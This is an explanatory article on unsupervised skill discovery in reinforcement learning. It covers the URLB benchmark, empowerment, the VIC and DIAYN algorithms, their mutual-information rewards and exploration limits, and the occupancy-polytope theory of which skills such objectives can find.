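# Unsupervised skill discovery and adaptation to an external reward

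## What does it mean to learn skills first and be given a goal later?

Unsupervised skill discovery is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent first learns a set of distinguishable behaviours, called skills, without a task or an external reward. When someone later gives it a task, it adapts these skills instead of starting from nothing. The earlier practice is meant to help it learn the task faster.

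In the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, introduced in *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a simulated four-legged robot first moves about for two million time steps with no task. The experimenters then reward it for jumping, and it has 100,000 more steps to learn to jump. During the first phase, it cannot prepare for jumping in particular. After the same practice, the robot also has to learn to stand, walk and run, each as a separate task. A two-legged walker and a robot arm have four tasks each, bringing the total to twelve.

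Agents are more often trained for one task from the start. *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark* (Laskin and Yarats, 2022) argues that this produces narrow agents that cannot reuse what they have learned, so training systems like the Go program AlphaGo on many tasks would probably take billions of steps per task. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the DIAYN method, gives two further reasons to learn skills first. If the reward arrives only when the agent reaches a goal, an untrained agent has no reward to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance. And in many practical settings, time in the environment is plentiful, but a person has to spend time judging the agent's behaviour.

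### The basic terms

At each time step the agent is in some state $s$ (for the robot, the positions and speeds of its body and joints) and takes an action $a$ (a command to its motors). A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with a reward $t$ steps away weighted by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below one, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in URLB, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

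An extrinsic reward, such as a reward for jumping, comes from outside the agent and specifies the task. The agent computes an intrinsic reward itself, for example from how badly it predicted the next observation or how easily an observer could recognise the skill it is running. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm will maximise either kind.

A skill is a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ with one extra input, a code $z$ that stays fixed while the skill runs. This lets a single neural network hold many skills: one code might make the agent trot and another make it roll over. URLB's version of DIAYN uses sixteen codes, and the agent draws a new one every 50 steps. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), the paper behind the earlier VIC method, calls a skill an "option" and gives it a special action that ends it.

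The last basic term, state occupancy, is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_t^{\pi}(s),$$

where $P_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at time $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. For any reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state, the expected return then follows from the occupancy alone:

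$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] = \sum_s \rho^{\pi}(s)\, r(s).$$

Suppose a skill keeps the robot in the air for a tenth of its discounted time, and the reward is 1 for every airborne step and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected return is $0.1/0.01 = 10$, out of a possible 100. If we know how much of its discounted time a skill spends in each state, we can calculate its expected return for any reward that depends only on the state, including one chosen after the agent learned the skill.

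### Measuring how distinct the skills are

To learn different skills without a task, the agent needs some number that goes up as the skills become more distinct. The usual choice is mutual information, which builds on entropy. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is the amount of uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) has it, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another. For skills $Z$ and states $S$ it has two equal forms:

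$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z).$$

Suppose an agent has two skills, $z_1$ and $z_2$, picks one by tossing a fair coin, and ends up on either the left or the right. The uncertainty in the choice of skill is $H(Z) = 1$ bit.

- If $z_1$ always leads left and $z_2$ always leads right, the agent's position gives the skill away. Then $H(Z \mid S) = 0$ and the mutual information is 1 bit, the most that two skills can have.
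- If each skill leads left half the time, the position is no clue at all, and the mutual information is 0.
- If $z_1$ leads left nine times in ten and $z_2$ leads right nine times in ten, an observer who finds the agent on the left should put 90% on $z_1$. The remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.53 bits.

The two forms of the equation are equivalent. The first rewards an agent for having many skills, each recognisable from the states it reaches. The second rewards an agent whose skills together reach many states, while each skill alone leads to predictable ones. VIC and DIAYN both use the first form and train a discriminator, a network that predicts which skill is running.

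Gregor and colleagues consider what happens when a third skill duplicates the second, so that both always lead right. An agent that picks evenly among the three has only about 0.92 bits of mutual information. If it goes left half the time and splits the other half between the duplicates in any proportion, it gets back to 1 bit. They conclude that such an agent really has only two options.

Mutual information does not depend on how far apart the states are. "Left" and "right" could be opposite ends of a room or two points a centimetre apart, and the mutual information would still be one bit. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge in the DIAYN paper that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart without making them meaningfully diverse. Mutual information also does not depend on the reward chosen later. Suppose neither of the two perfect skills above ever takes the robot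 off the ground. They still score the full bit, but their occupancy of airborne states is zero, so by the occupancy formula both have zero return when the reward is for being airborne.

### Empowerment, and how skill discovery descends from it

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

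$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega}\; I(a_1,\dots,a_K;\, s' \mid s),$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_K$ is a sequence of $K$ actions starting from state $s$, $s'$ is the state at the end, and $\omega$ is the probability with which the agent would choose each sequence. In a world without chance this comes to the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. With eight reachable states, empowerment is 3 bits.

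Empowerment describes what an agent could do from a given state. The introductory paper *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the choice of actions that maximizes the agent's potential influence is used to calculate empowerment, not to decide how the agent acts. An agent that seeks empowerment moves towards states from which it could reach many others. Mohamed and Rezende note that some authors therefore call the measure "preparedness".

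VIC kept this measure but replaced the fixed sequences of actions with policies that respond to the current state. The change matters when the environment is noisy. Gregor and colleagues tested both versions on a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms in which the agent was randomly pushed off course. An agent that had to choose all its actions in advance had an empowerment equivalent to reaching about 4.7 different states, compared with 45.9 for an agent that could respond to its position at each step.

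The classical empowerment calculation optimises how often to make each choice, while the link from choices to outcomes stays fixed. In skill discovery, learning a skill changes the outcomes its code leads to. VIC learns both the skills and how often to pick each one. DIAYN picks its codes uniformly throughout and learns only the skills, though Eysenbach and colleagues still interpret its objective as the empowerment of a hierarchical agent whose actions are skills. Gregor and colleagues put learning at the centre because something being possible is no use to an agent that cannot learn to do it.

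### Having options is different from reaching a goal

Gregor and colleagues name two uses for their method. In the first, an agent uses its skills to earn an external reward. In the second, it treats control as the goal and looks for states in which it has as many options as possible. An agent that is very good at finding options could still be bad at earning a given reward.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case where a robot assistant that maximised a person's empowerment would leave them unable to attain any goal. The person has one of four possible goals and three time steps in which to reach it, and the robot decides which controls work. If it enables a board of seven switches and blocks the goals, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step, which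 makes $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot instead freezes the board and unblocks the goals, only 13 histories remain (one of four goals at one of three moments, or no goal). Empowerment drops to 3.70 bits, but the person always attains their goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a robot helping a person, so their work is not evidence about how often practising agents end up with the equivalent of a switchboard. The mathematics does carry over, since skill discovery maximises the same kind of quantity. They also prove that an agent that can reliably attain any of $N$ mutually exclusive goals must have at least $\log_2 N$ bits of empowerment. The converse does not hold, because no amount of empowerment guarantees that an agent can attain even one of those goals.

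So researchers have to test whether skills help with a reward. The VIC paper includes a small test. The agent explored a 15-by-15 grid of four rooms for various lengths of time, and then the experimenters placed a reward at one location. The agent learned to collect the reward significantly faster after this practice than without it. Gregor and colleagues call this a proof of principle, which seems right. The agent was rewarded for being in a particular place and had already practised getting to different places, so this is about as favourable a case as one could choose.

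### The two-phase protocol

In the VIC experiment, the agent practises without knowing the objective, then learns the objective and has limited time to collect reward. Later work follows the same outline, which Laskin and colleagues turned into a standard procedure.

In the first phase, pre-training, the agent acts, stores the resulting experience, and updates its networks using only an intrinsic reward. The experimenters save copies after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps to see whether longer practice helps. In the second phase, fine-tuning, they load a saved copy for each task, clear its stored experience, and train it for another 100,000 steps on the extrinsic reward. The body and the physics stay the same, but the reward is new. Laskin and colleagues count the benchmark as solved when an agent matches, within those 100,000 steps, a reference agent that trained on the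 task itself for two million. They report scores as normalised return, which is the agent's return divided by the reference agent's.

Fine-tuning is only one way to use what the agent has learned:

- **Initialisation** starts the new learner from the pre-trained weights; Eysenbach and colleagues do this in the DIAYN paper with whichever skill already earns the most on the task.
- **A meta-controller** is a higher-level policy that learns which skill to run next, so that a single decision covers many time steps.
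- **Planning** searches for a good skill or series of skills using predictions of where each one leads, which is easier if similar codes lead to similar places.
- **Zero-shot transfer** produces a policy for the new reward with no further policy training.

### Three meanings of "speeds up"

Claims that skills speed up learning can mean different things, depending on whether they count the training that produced the skills. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, surveyed methods that carry knowledge from one task to another and found that a key difficulty was deciding whether to count the earlier training. The same difficulty arises when the earlier training has no task.

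One meaning is that the agent needs fewer rewarded steps to reach a given level of performance. This is the natural measure if rewards take a lot of work to provide, as when a person has to judge each attempt. The measure depends on the level chosen, and Taylor and Stone warn that the choice can be arbitrary.

Another is that the agent needs fewer steps in total, with practice included. Suppose a method let the robot match the reference agent at jumping after 100,000 rewarded steps, a twentieth of the number the reference agent took. With practice included, the total would be 2.1 million steps, slightly more than the two million it takes to train for jumping directly. If the method did equally well on the same robot's other three tasks, the total for all four would be 2.4 million steps, compared with eight million for training on each directly. Whether the method saves steps therefore depends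 on whether practice is counted and how many tasks share it.

The third meaning is a higher return within a fixed number of rewarded steps, which is what URLB measures. This makes methods easy to compare, but a higher return does not translate directly into time saved. An agent with twice the return of another after 100,000 steps has not necessarily learned twice as fast, and the other may catch up later.

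Most claims in this field don't count the steps an agent spends learning skills before it is given a goal. Eysenbach and colleagues omit these pre-training steps from DIAYN's learning curves, assuming that pre-training is free or that many tasks will share it. Laskin and colleagues likewise justify their definition of a solved benchmark by assuming that reward-free interaction is unlimited.

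## How do VIC and DIAYN learn skills without a reward?

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a reward for each step or attempt. Mutual information describes a whole set of skills at once, and calculating it exactly requires probabilities that the agent does not know. VIC and DIAYN therefore both reward the agent for reaching states where the discriminator correctly predicts the current skill.

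### From mutual information to a reward

The two forms of the mutual information require different probabilities. To use $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$, the agent would need $p(s)$, the probability of each state when all the skills are pooled. Gregor and colleagues point out that $p(s)$ is difficult to obtain because it requires summing over every skill. For a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous measurements, it also requires estimating a density in that many dimensions.

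$H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$ is easier to work with. The agent draws the codes from $p(z)$ itself, so it can calculate $H(Z)$. The other term needs only $p(z \mid s)$, the probability of each code given the state. The agent can't calculate this exactly either, since it depends on how often each skill visits that state, but it can train a classifier to approximate it by predicting the code from the state. The training examples need no separate labelling, because each state is recorded with the code the agent was running.

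Call the network's estimate $q(z \mid s)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm gives

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

a step that *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) sets out in full. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they agree and can never be negative. Dropping it, and writing $H(Z)$ as $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(z)]$, therefore leaves a lower bound:

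$$I(S;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big].$$

In the earlier example, two skills each end up on their own side nine times in ten, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A discriminator that assigns the likelier skill a probability of only 70% gives a bound of 0.36 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 99% gives 0.32 bits. The bound reaches 0.53 only when the discriminator assigns 90%, the true probability. So an inaccurate discriminator, on average, makes the skills look less distinct than they are.

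The expression inside the expectation is the intrinsic reward. The policy raises its average by steering each skill to states where the skill is easy to guess, and the discriminator raises it by guessing more accurately. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes this as a cooperative game, and Eysenbach and colleagues argue that cooperation avoids many of the instabilities of methods that train two networks against each other. Logarithms from here on are natural, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

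The DIAYN and URLB papers each contain a slip that can confuse readers. In one sentence, the DIAYN paper introduces the mutual information between skills and states but prints it as $I(A;Z)$, where $A$ stands for actions. The equation that follows has the correct $I(S;Z)$. The URLB paper's text assigns the form $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$ to DIAYN and VIC, but its table lists DIAYN's reward as $\log q$ of the skill given the observation, plus a constant. That reward comes from $H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$.

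### One round of VIC

VIC judges a skill only by where it ends. It draws its codes from a prior, a learned distribution $p(z \mid s_0)$ that depends on the starting state $s_0$. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, print the training loop, which runs as follows:

1. In state $s_0$, the agent draws a code $z$ from the prior.
2. It follows the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ until the skill terminates in a final state $s_f$.
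3. The discriminator $q(z \mid s_0, s_f)$ takes a training step towards the code that the agent actually used.
4. The agent computes the reward $\log q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(z \mid s_0)$.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of this reward.
6. The prior shifts towards codes that earned more than expected.
7. The final state becomes the next starting state.

Gregor and colleagues interpret the reward as a measure of how many distinct outcomes the agent can choose among. Suppose an agent picks uniformly among 30 skills, and the discriminator, looking at the final state, assigns a probability of 1/3 to the skill the agent used. About three skills lead to similar final states, so the 30 skills amount to ten distinct outcomes, and the reward is $\ln(30/3) = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. Averaged over attempts, the reward estimates the empowerment of the starting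 state.

Gregor and colleagues first tested VIC in a small grid world where the agent was pushed in a random direction after a fifth of its steps. The agent had 30 skills, each with a 5% chance of ending at every step. They kept the prior uniform instead of learning it. After training, the skills led the agent to different, compact areas of the grid.

Gregor and colleagues used a second grid to show why they preferred closed-loop policies, which respond to the current state, to open-loop ones, which fix the sequence of actions in advance. In this grid, a narrow corridor leads into an open square laid out like a chessboard. On half of the square's cells only left and right are safe, and on the others only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent back to a corner, where it stays stuck for a long time. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that fixed its actions in advance soon loses track of which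 kind of cell it is on. When they calculated open-loop empowerment exactly, it was low in the square and fell as the sequences grew from one action to six, so an agent that relied on this estimate would stay in the corridor. With closed-loop skills, the agent learned to travel to different parts of the square.

The algorithm was hard to scale up. It worked with 30 skills and a linear function, but failed when Gregor and colleagues used neural networks instead. The policy has to learn from a noisy reward that keeps changing as the discriminator learns. The method worked when they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. Even then, only some runs succeeded with a continuous range of codes.

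### VIC without explicit codes

Gregor and colleagues' answer to these difficulties was a second algorithm that drops the codes and treats the agent's own actions as the choice. One network, $\pi^p$, picks actions from the history so far. Another, $\pi^q$, also receives the final observation $x_f$ and tries to tell which action the agent took at each step. With $\tau_t$ for the history up to step $t$, the reward for a whole attempt is

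$$r = \sum_t \big[\log \pi^q(a_t \mid \tau_t, x_f) - \log \pi^p(a_t \mid \tau_t)\big].$$

If knowing the final state makes an action easier to guess, the action affected that state. If the agent turns left or right with equal probability and the final state reveals which way it turned, the reward for that step is $\ln(1/0.5) \approx 0.69$ nats. The network that guesses the actions can learn from any experience, even random wandering, because every attempt produces a final state and a record of the actions that led to it.

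This version produced VIC's most impressive results. In a noise-free 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, the agent reached an average empowerment of 6.0 nats for attempts of 25 steps, which corresponds to $e^{6.0} \approx 403$ different states. An agent acting at random for 25 steps rarely gets through a door. In a 6-by-6 grid with three blocks to push, the average empowerment was 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 arrangements.

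In another test, the agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower the value of either one, but the environment chose a new handwritten example each time. There are 100 pairs of digits and billions of possible pictures. The agent reached 4.6 nats, equivalent to 99.5 states, so it had learned to distinguish the pairs of digits and ignore differences in handwriting, which it couldn't control.

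Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, found a problem with this second algorithm in environments with chance. Kwon treats the whole trajectory, states included, as the option. Its mutual information with the final state then has another part, which the reward omits:

$$\sum_t \log \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, s_f)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t)}.$$

In a deterministic environment both probabilities are 1, so the missing part is zero. Suppose instead that the agent can reach a far room only if ten doors all open, and each opens half the time. If the agent arrived, every door must have opened, so each adds $\ln(1/0.5) \approx 0.69$ nats to the missing part, about 6.9 in all. The missing part grows with the length of the journey, so it affects distant places most. In Kwon's noisy grids, the original algorithm failed to reach the far rooms, while two corrected versions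 that also model the environment's transitions reached the maximum. VIC's version with explicit codes does not have this bias.

However, Kwon's correction changes what the agent gets credit for. Once the option includes the states along the way, the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state, whatever produced it. For example, if a coin toss sends an agent left or right regardless of its action, the agent scores one bit by the corrected measure and zero by Gregor and colleagues' reward. The correction helped the agent spread out in Kwon's grids, but the original reward is arguably closer to a measure of control. The earlier comparison of open-loop and closed-loop agents in the noisy four-room grid also used the algorithm without codes, so how to interpret its figures depends on which measure one prefers.

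### One round of DIAYN

DIAYN returns to explicit codes and makes three changes. It holds the prior uniform, it applies the discriminator to every state instead of the last one, and it makes each skill act as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z).$$

The term $I(A;Z \mid S)$ is the information that actions give about the skill once the state is known. Eysenbach and colleagues subtract it so that an onlooker can tell skills apart by their effects. If a robot arm grips a cup harder and the cup does not move, the onlooker sees no difference. After cancellation, the objective is the mutual information between states and skills plus $H(A \mid S, Z)$, the randomness of each skill's actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method in this form, with an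 adjustable weight on the randomness.

A round of training has four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one of $N$ codes with equal probability and keeps it until the episode ends, after at most 1,000 steps.
2. At each step it acts, and the discriminator estimates from the state how likely each code is.
3. The agent receives the reward $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$. An algorithm called soft actor-critic updates the policy to maximise this reward plus a bonus for random actions, with a weight of 0.1.
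4. The discriminator trains on the visited states, with the true code as the label.

The bonus for randomness is meant to push skills apart. A skill that moves randomly near the states another skill visits will often enter them and become hard to recognise, so it scores higher when it stays farther away. Eysenbach and colleagues tested different weights for the bonus on a point moving in a box. With a small weight, skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. A larger weight spread them over more of the box, and a still larger one made them hard to tell apart.

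DIAYN scores every state, so the agent gets feedback much more often than it does from VIC's single reward at the end. Skills can still visit the same states at first. When Eysenbach and colleagues started the agent in a hallway that opened into a large room, all the skills went down the hallway together, earning little reward, and then separated in the room.

When the prior is uniform, the term $-\log p(z)$ is the same for every state and skill, and *Divide, Discover, Deploy* notes that one can then leave it out. This is safe if every episode has the same length, but not if the agent can end an episode early, for instance by falling over. With four skills and a discriminator that is 70% sure, the reward without the constant is $\ln 0.7 \approx -0.36$ per step, so the agent loses less by falling at once. Including the constant makes the reward positive, so the agent gains more by staying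 upright. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term for this reason, and recommend removing it in tasks where finishing early is desirable.

### Why DIAYN does not learn its prior

Keeping the prior uniform seems to reduce flexibility, because it rules out the earlier remedy for duplicate skills. Once the skills are fixed, learning the prior can only raise the mutual information.

The trouble comes from learning the prior while the skills are still developing. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the best prior for a given discriminator as

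$$p(z) \propto \exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim z}[\log q(z \mid s)]\big),$$

so the agent picks a skill more often the more recognisable it already is. Suppose that one skill out of four has become distinctive and the discriminator recognises it with 90% confidence, while the other three still look alike and get 30% each. The formula gives the distinctive skill half of all episodes and each of the others a sixth, down from a quarter. The three skills that most need practice now get less of it, which makes them less likely to catch up. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that accumulate.

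"Diversity Is All You Need" compares learning the prior over skills with keeping it fixed, using the effective number of skills, $e^{H(Z)}$, which equals $N$ when the agent picks all $N$ equally often. Starting from 50 skills, learning the prior cut the effective number by about a factor of ten. The tests used a two-legged running robot called Half Cheetah, a pendulum that the agent has to balance, and a car that has to climb out of a valley. The "VIC" in these tests was DIAYN with a learned prior added, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prior well but is weaker evidence about Gregor and colleagues' algorithm as published.

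Božić and colleagues object that DIAYN loses something useful by fixing the prior. In VIC, each skill starts where the last one ended, and the prior depends on that starting state. If a skill leaves the robot stuck on its back, the skills that follow will be indistinguishable and earn little intrinsic reward. DIAYN runs one skill for the whole episode and then resets, so a skill that ends with the robot on its back can earn as much as any other. They did not test this argument by running VIC on the same robots.

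### The reward has a ceiling

With $N$ equally likely skills, DIAYN's reward is $\ln q(z \mid s) + \ln N$. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no state can pay more than $\ln N$. For four skills, the reward depends on the discriminator's confidence in the skill that is running as follows:

| Probability given to the running skill | Reward per step (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.61 |
| 0.25 (a blind guess) | 0 |
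| 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

With four equally likely skills, raising the discriminator's probability for the correct skill from 25% to 70% increases the reward by $\ln(0.7/0.25) \approx 1.03$ nats. Raising it from 70% to 100% adds another 0.36. Suppose one skill walks to the right, and the discriminator identifies it with 99% probability once the robot is a metre from the start. Walking a hundred metres or doing a somersault instead can add at most 0.01 nats per step. The agent can still gain by becoming recognisable sooner, because it collects the reward at every step, but this favours differences that are quick and easy to produce. Using 50 skills raises the maximum reward to $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$ nats per step and requires 50 recognisable behaviours, but these may still all be easy.

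Eysenbach and colleagues' analysis of a small grid leads to the same point. They say that the unique optimum is to divide the grid evenly, with each skill roaming over its own part, but the proof in their appendix establishes less. Without the bonus for randomness, two skills that each roam over half the grid reach the maximum of $\ln 2$, but so do two skills that each stand still on a different square. The bonus favours the roaming skills because standing still restricts the choice of actions. With the bonus, they show only that the even division comes close to the optimum, and that it gets closer as the grid grows.

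What the agent learns can therefore depend heavily on the environment. Eysenbach and colleagues reported that Half Cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. When Božić and colleagues reran DIAYN with the original settings and 50 skills, Half Cheetah instead learned to hold static poses, some of them on its back, although the discriminator's error showed that it had met the objective. They reproduced the original paper's varied hopping on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so a fallen pose earns nothing further, whereas Half Cheetah's episodes continue. Running and lying still can both maximise the objective, so the two reports are compatible, and the objective alone does not determine which behaviour appears.

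DIAYN's objective can limit exploration even when it is optimised perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out DIAYN's exact optimum in a five-state world where one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works and the others reveal nothing about it. Every optimal set of skills takes the revealing action at most half the time. This limit comes from the objective itself, because the analysis uses the true mutual information rather than a learned discriminator. The result covers only one constructed world, and it measures what the agent finds out, not how useful its skills would be.

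### Why new states pay badly

The ceiling removes the incentive to go further once the skills are distinct. Gregor and colleagues noticed that VIC also discourages exploration while the skills are still developing. A new state might be the beginning of a new skill, so an agent seeking control ought to investigate it. But the discriminator has no training examples from that state and will probably misidentify the skill. The agent then gets a low reward and learns to avoid the state, so the discriminator never gets the examples it needs. Gregor and colleagues found that the method described the options within a familiar region well but seemed unable to expand beyond it.

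Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, put numbers on this. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, the reward is $\ln N$. In a state that no skill has visited, they assume that the discriminator spreads its guess evenly, which gives

$$\ln\frac{1}{N} + \ln N = 0.$$

With four skills, an agent that visits ten new states earns about 13.9 nats less than if it had stayed in familiar ones, assuming the discriminator gives each skill equal probability in the new states. If the discriminator instead gives the skill in use a probability of only 5%, the agent loses a further 1.61 nats per step. Ten-skill agents that Campos and colleagues trained in a maze mostly stayed in the first room and did not get beyond the states that an untrained policy already visited.

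Neural networks do not necessarily become uncertain in unfamiliar states, though. Campos and colleagues plotted a trained discriminator's output over the maze and found that it had extended its division of the visited area into places no skill had reached. A skill that continued outwards through its own sector would then keep its full reward, so the agent would lose no reward by going further, but would gain none either.

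Božić and colleagues argue that a zero reward for an unseen state is not a defect, because an agent that seeks empowerment should value states from which it knows what it can do and be neutral about the rest. They attribute the agent's failure to explore to the high reward it already collects where it is. On either account, the agent has little reason to leave. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, attribute the problem to the discriminator's lack of training data, since the agent can't distinguish a low reward caused by too little data from a low reward for a skill that is hard to recognise.

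## What can theory promise about a reward not yet known?

A discriminator can confirm that an agent's skills are distinct, but not that they will help with a reward nobody has specified yet. Eysenbach and colleagues prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that skills which maximise mutual information can leave out the best policy for a given reward, however many skills the agent learns. They also prove that the average of those skills is, in a precise sense, the best starting point if the reward could be anything. Both proofs assume a finite number of states, a reward that depends only on the state, and an algorithm that maximises the true mutual information.

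### Policies as points and rewards as directions

A policy's state occupancy is the fraction of time it spends in each state, so the numbers add up to one. With three states, every policy is a point on a triangle, and each corner stands for spending all the time in one state. An agent usually cannot reach every point on the triangle. For example, if it sometimes slips into state two whatever it does, no policy can spend all its time in state one.

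The occupancies an agent can achieve form a convex set. Given two policies, the agent can achieve any occupancy on the line between theirs by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose which one to follow. A single policy can achieve the same occupancy without the coin by mixing the two policies' actions in each state according to how much time each policy spends there. The set of achievable occupancies is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Each vertex (corner) is the occupancy of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, although some deterministic policies have occupancies elsewhere in the polytope.

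By the occupancy formula, the expected return is proportional to $\sum_s \rho^{\pi}(s)\,r(s)$. A reward therefore defines a direction, and the best policy's occupancy is the point of the polytope farthest in that direction. At least one vertex is among the farthest points, so every state-based reward has an optimal policy at a vertex. Conversely, each vertex is the farthest point in some direction and is therefore optimal for some reward.

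An ideal repertoire would have one policy for every vertex. Given a reward, the agent would only have to find the policy that earned the most. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such repertoire the vertex discovery problem.

### Where mutual information places the skills

The mutual information between skills and states is also an average distance:

$$I(S;Z) = \sum_z p(z)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,\bar\rho\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

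Here $\rho(\cdot \mid z)$ is the occupancy of skill $z$, and $\bar\rho$ is the average occupancy across skills, weighted by how often the agent runs each one. Suppose the algorithm can assign any probability to any policy.

If a skill is not at a vertex, its occupancy is a weighted average of several vertices. Replacing the skill with those vertices, with the same weights, leaves $\bar\rho$ unchanged but raises the average divergence from it. An optimal set therefore contains only vertices, and every skill in it is the best policy for some reward.

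The algorithm can also gain by shifting probability from a skill near the average $\bar\rho$ to a policy farther away. At the optimum no such gain remains, so all the skills in use must be equally far from $\bar\rho$, and no achievable policy can be farther.

A small example shows what this excludes. A world has three states and three actions, and each action draws the next state from a fixed distribution, regardless of the current state. If we ignore the start state, always taking one action gives an occupancy equal to that action's distribution. Any other policy gives a mixture of the three distributions.

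| Action repeated | Share of time in states 1, 2, 3 | Divergence from the skills' average (nats) | Probability as a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.463 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.463 | 1/2 |
| Third | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.140 | 0 |

The first two actions become the skills, with an average occupancy of (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). The divergence of the first is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.475} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.475} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 0.463.$$

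The third action is much closer to the average, so it gets probability zero. Running all three equally often would lower the mutual information from 0.463 to 0.334 nats.

Now suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in state three. Either skill earns 0.05 per step on average, while the third action would earn 0.20. An agent that tries its skills and keeps the best one therefore gets a quarter of the available reward.

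More codes do not help. An agent with sixteen codes would reach the maximum with eight copies of each skill. Even an agent with exactly three codes, which it must use equally often, as in DIAYN, does better by duplicating a skill. Giving two codes to the first action and one to the second yields 0.420 nats, while giving each action its own code yields 0.334.

### Why the skills cannot cover every optimal policy

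Eysenbach and colleagues also bound the number of distinct skills by counting equations and unknowns. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the average occupancy has $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ free coordinates, since its entries add up to one. The common distance from the average to the skills is one more unknown. Each distinct skill adds an equation, because its divergence from the average must equal that distance. After $|\mathcal{S}|$ skills, the equations fix all the unknowns, and another skill fits only if it happens to lie at the same distance. Barring such coincidences, the agent learns at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ distinct skills, and any further codes are duplicates.

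The polytope can have as many as $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ vertices, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 vertices but at most ten skills. Having more vertices than states is not the only obstacle, since the three-action world has three of each and the algorithm still leaves out one vertex.

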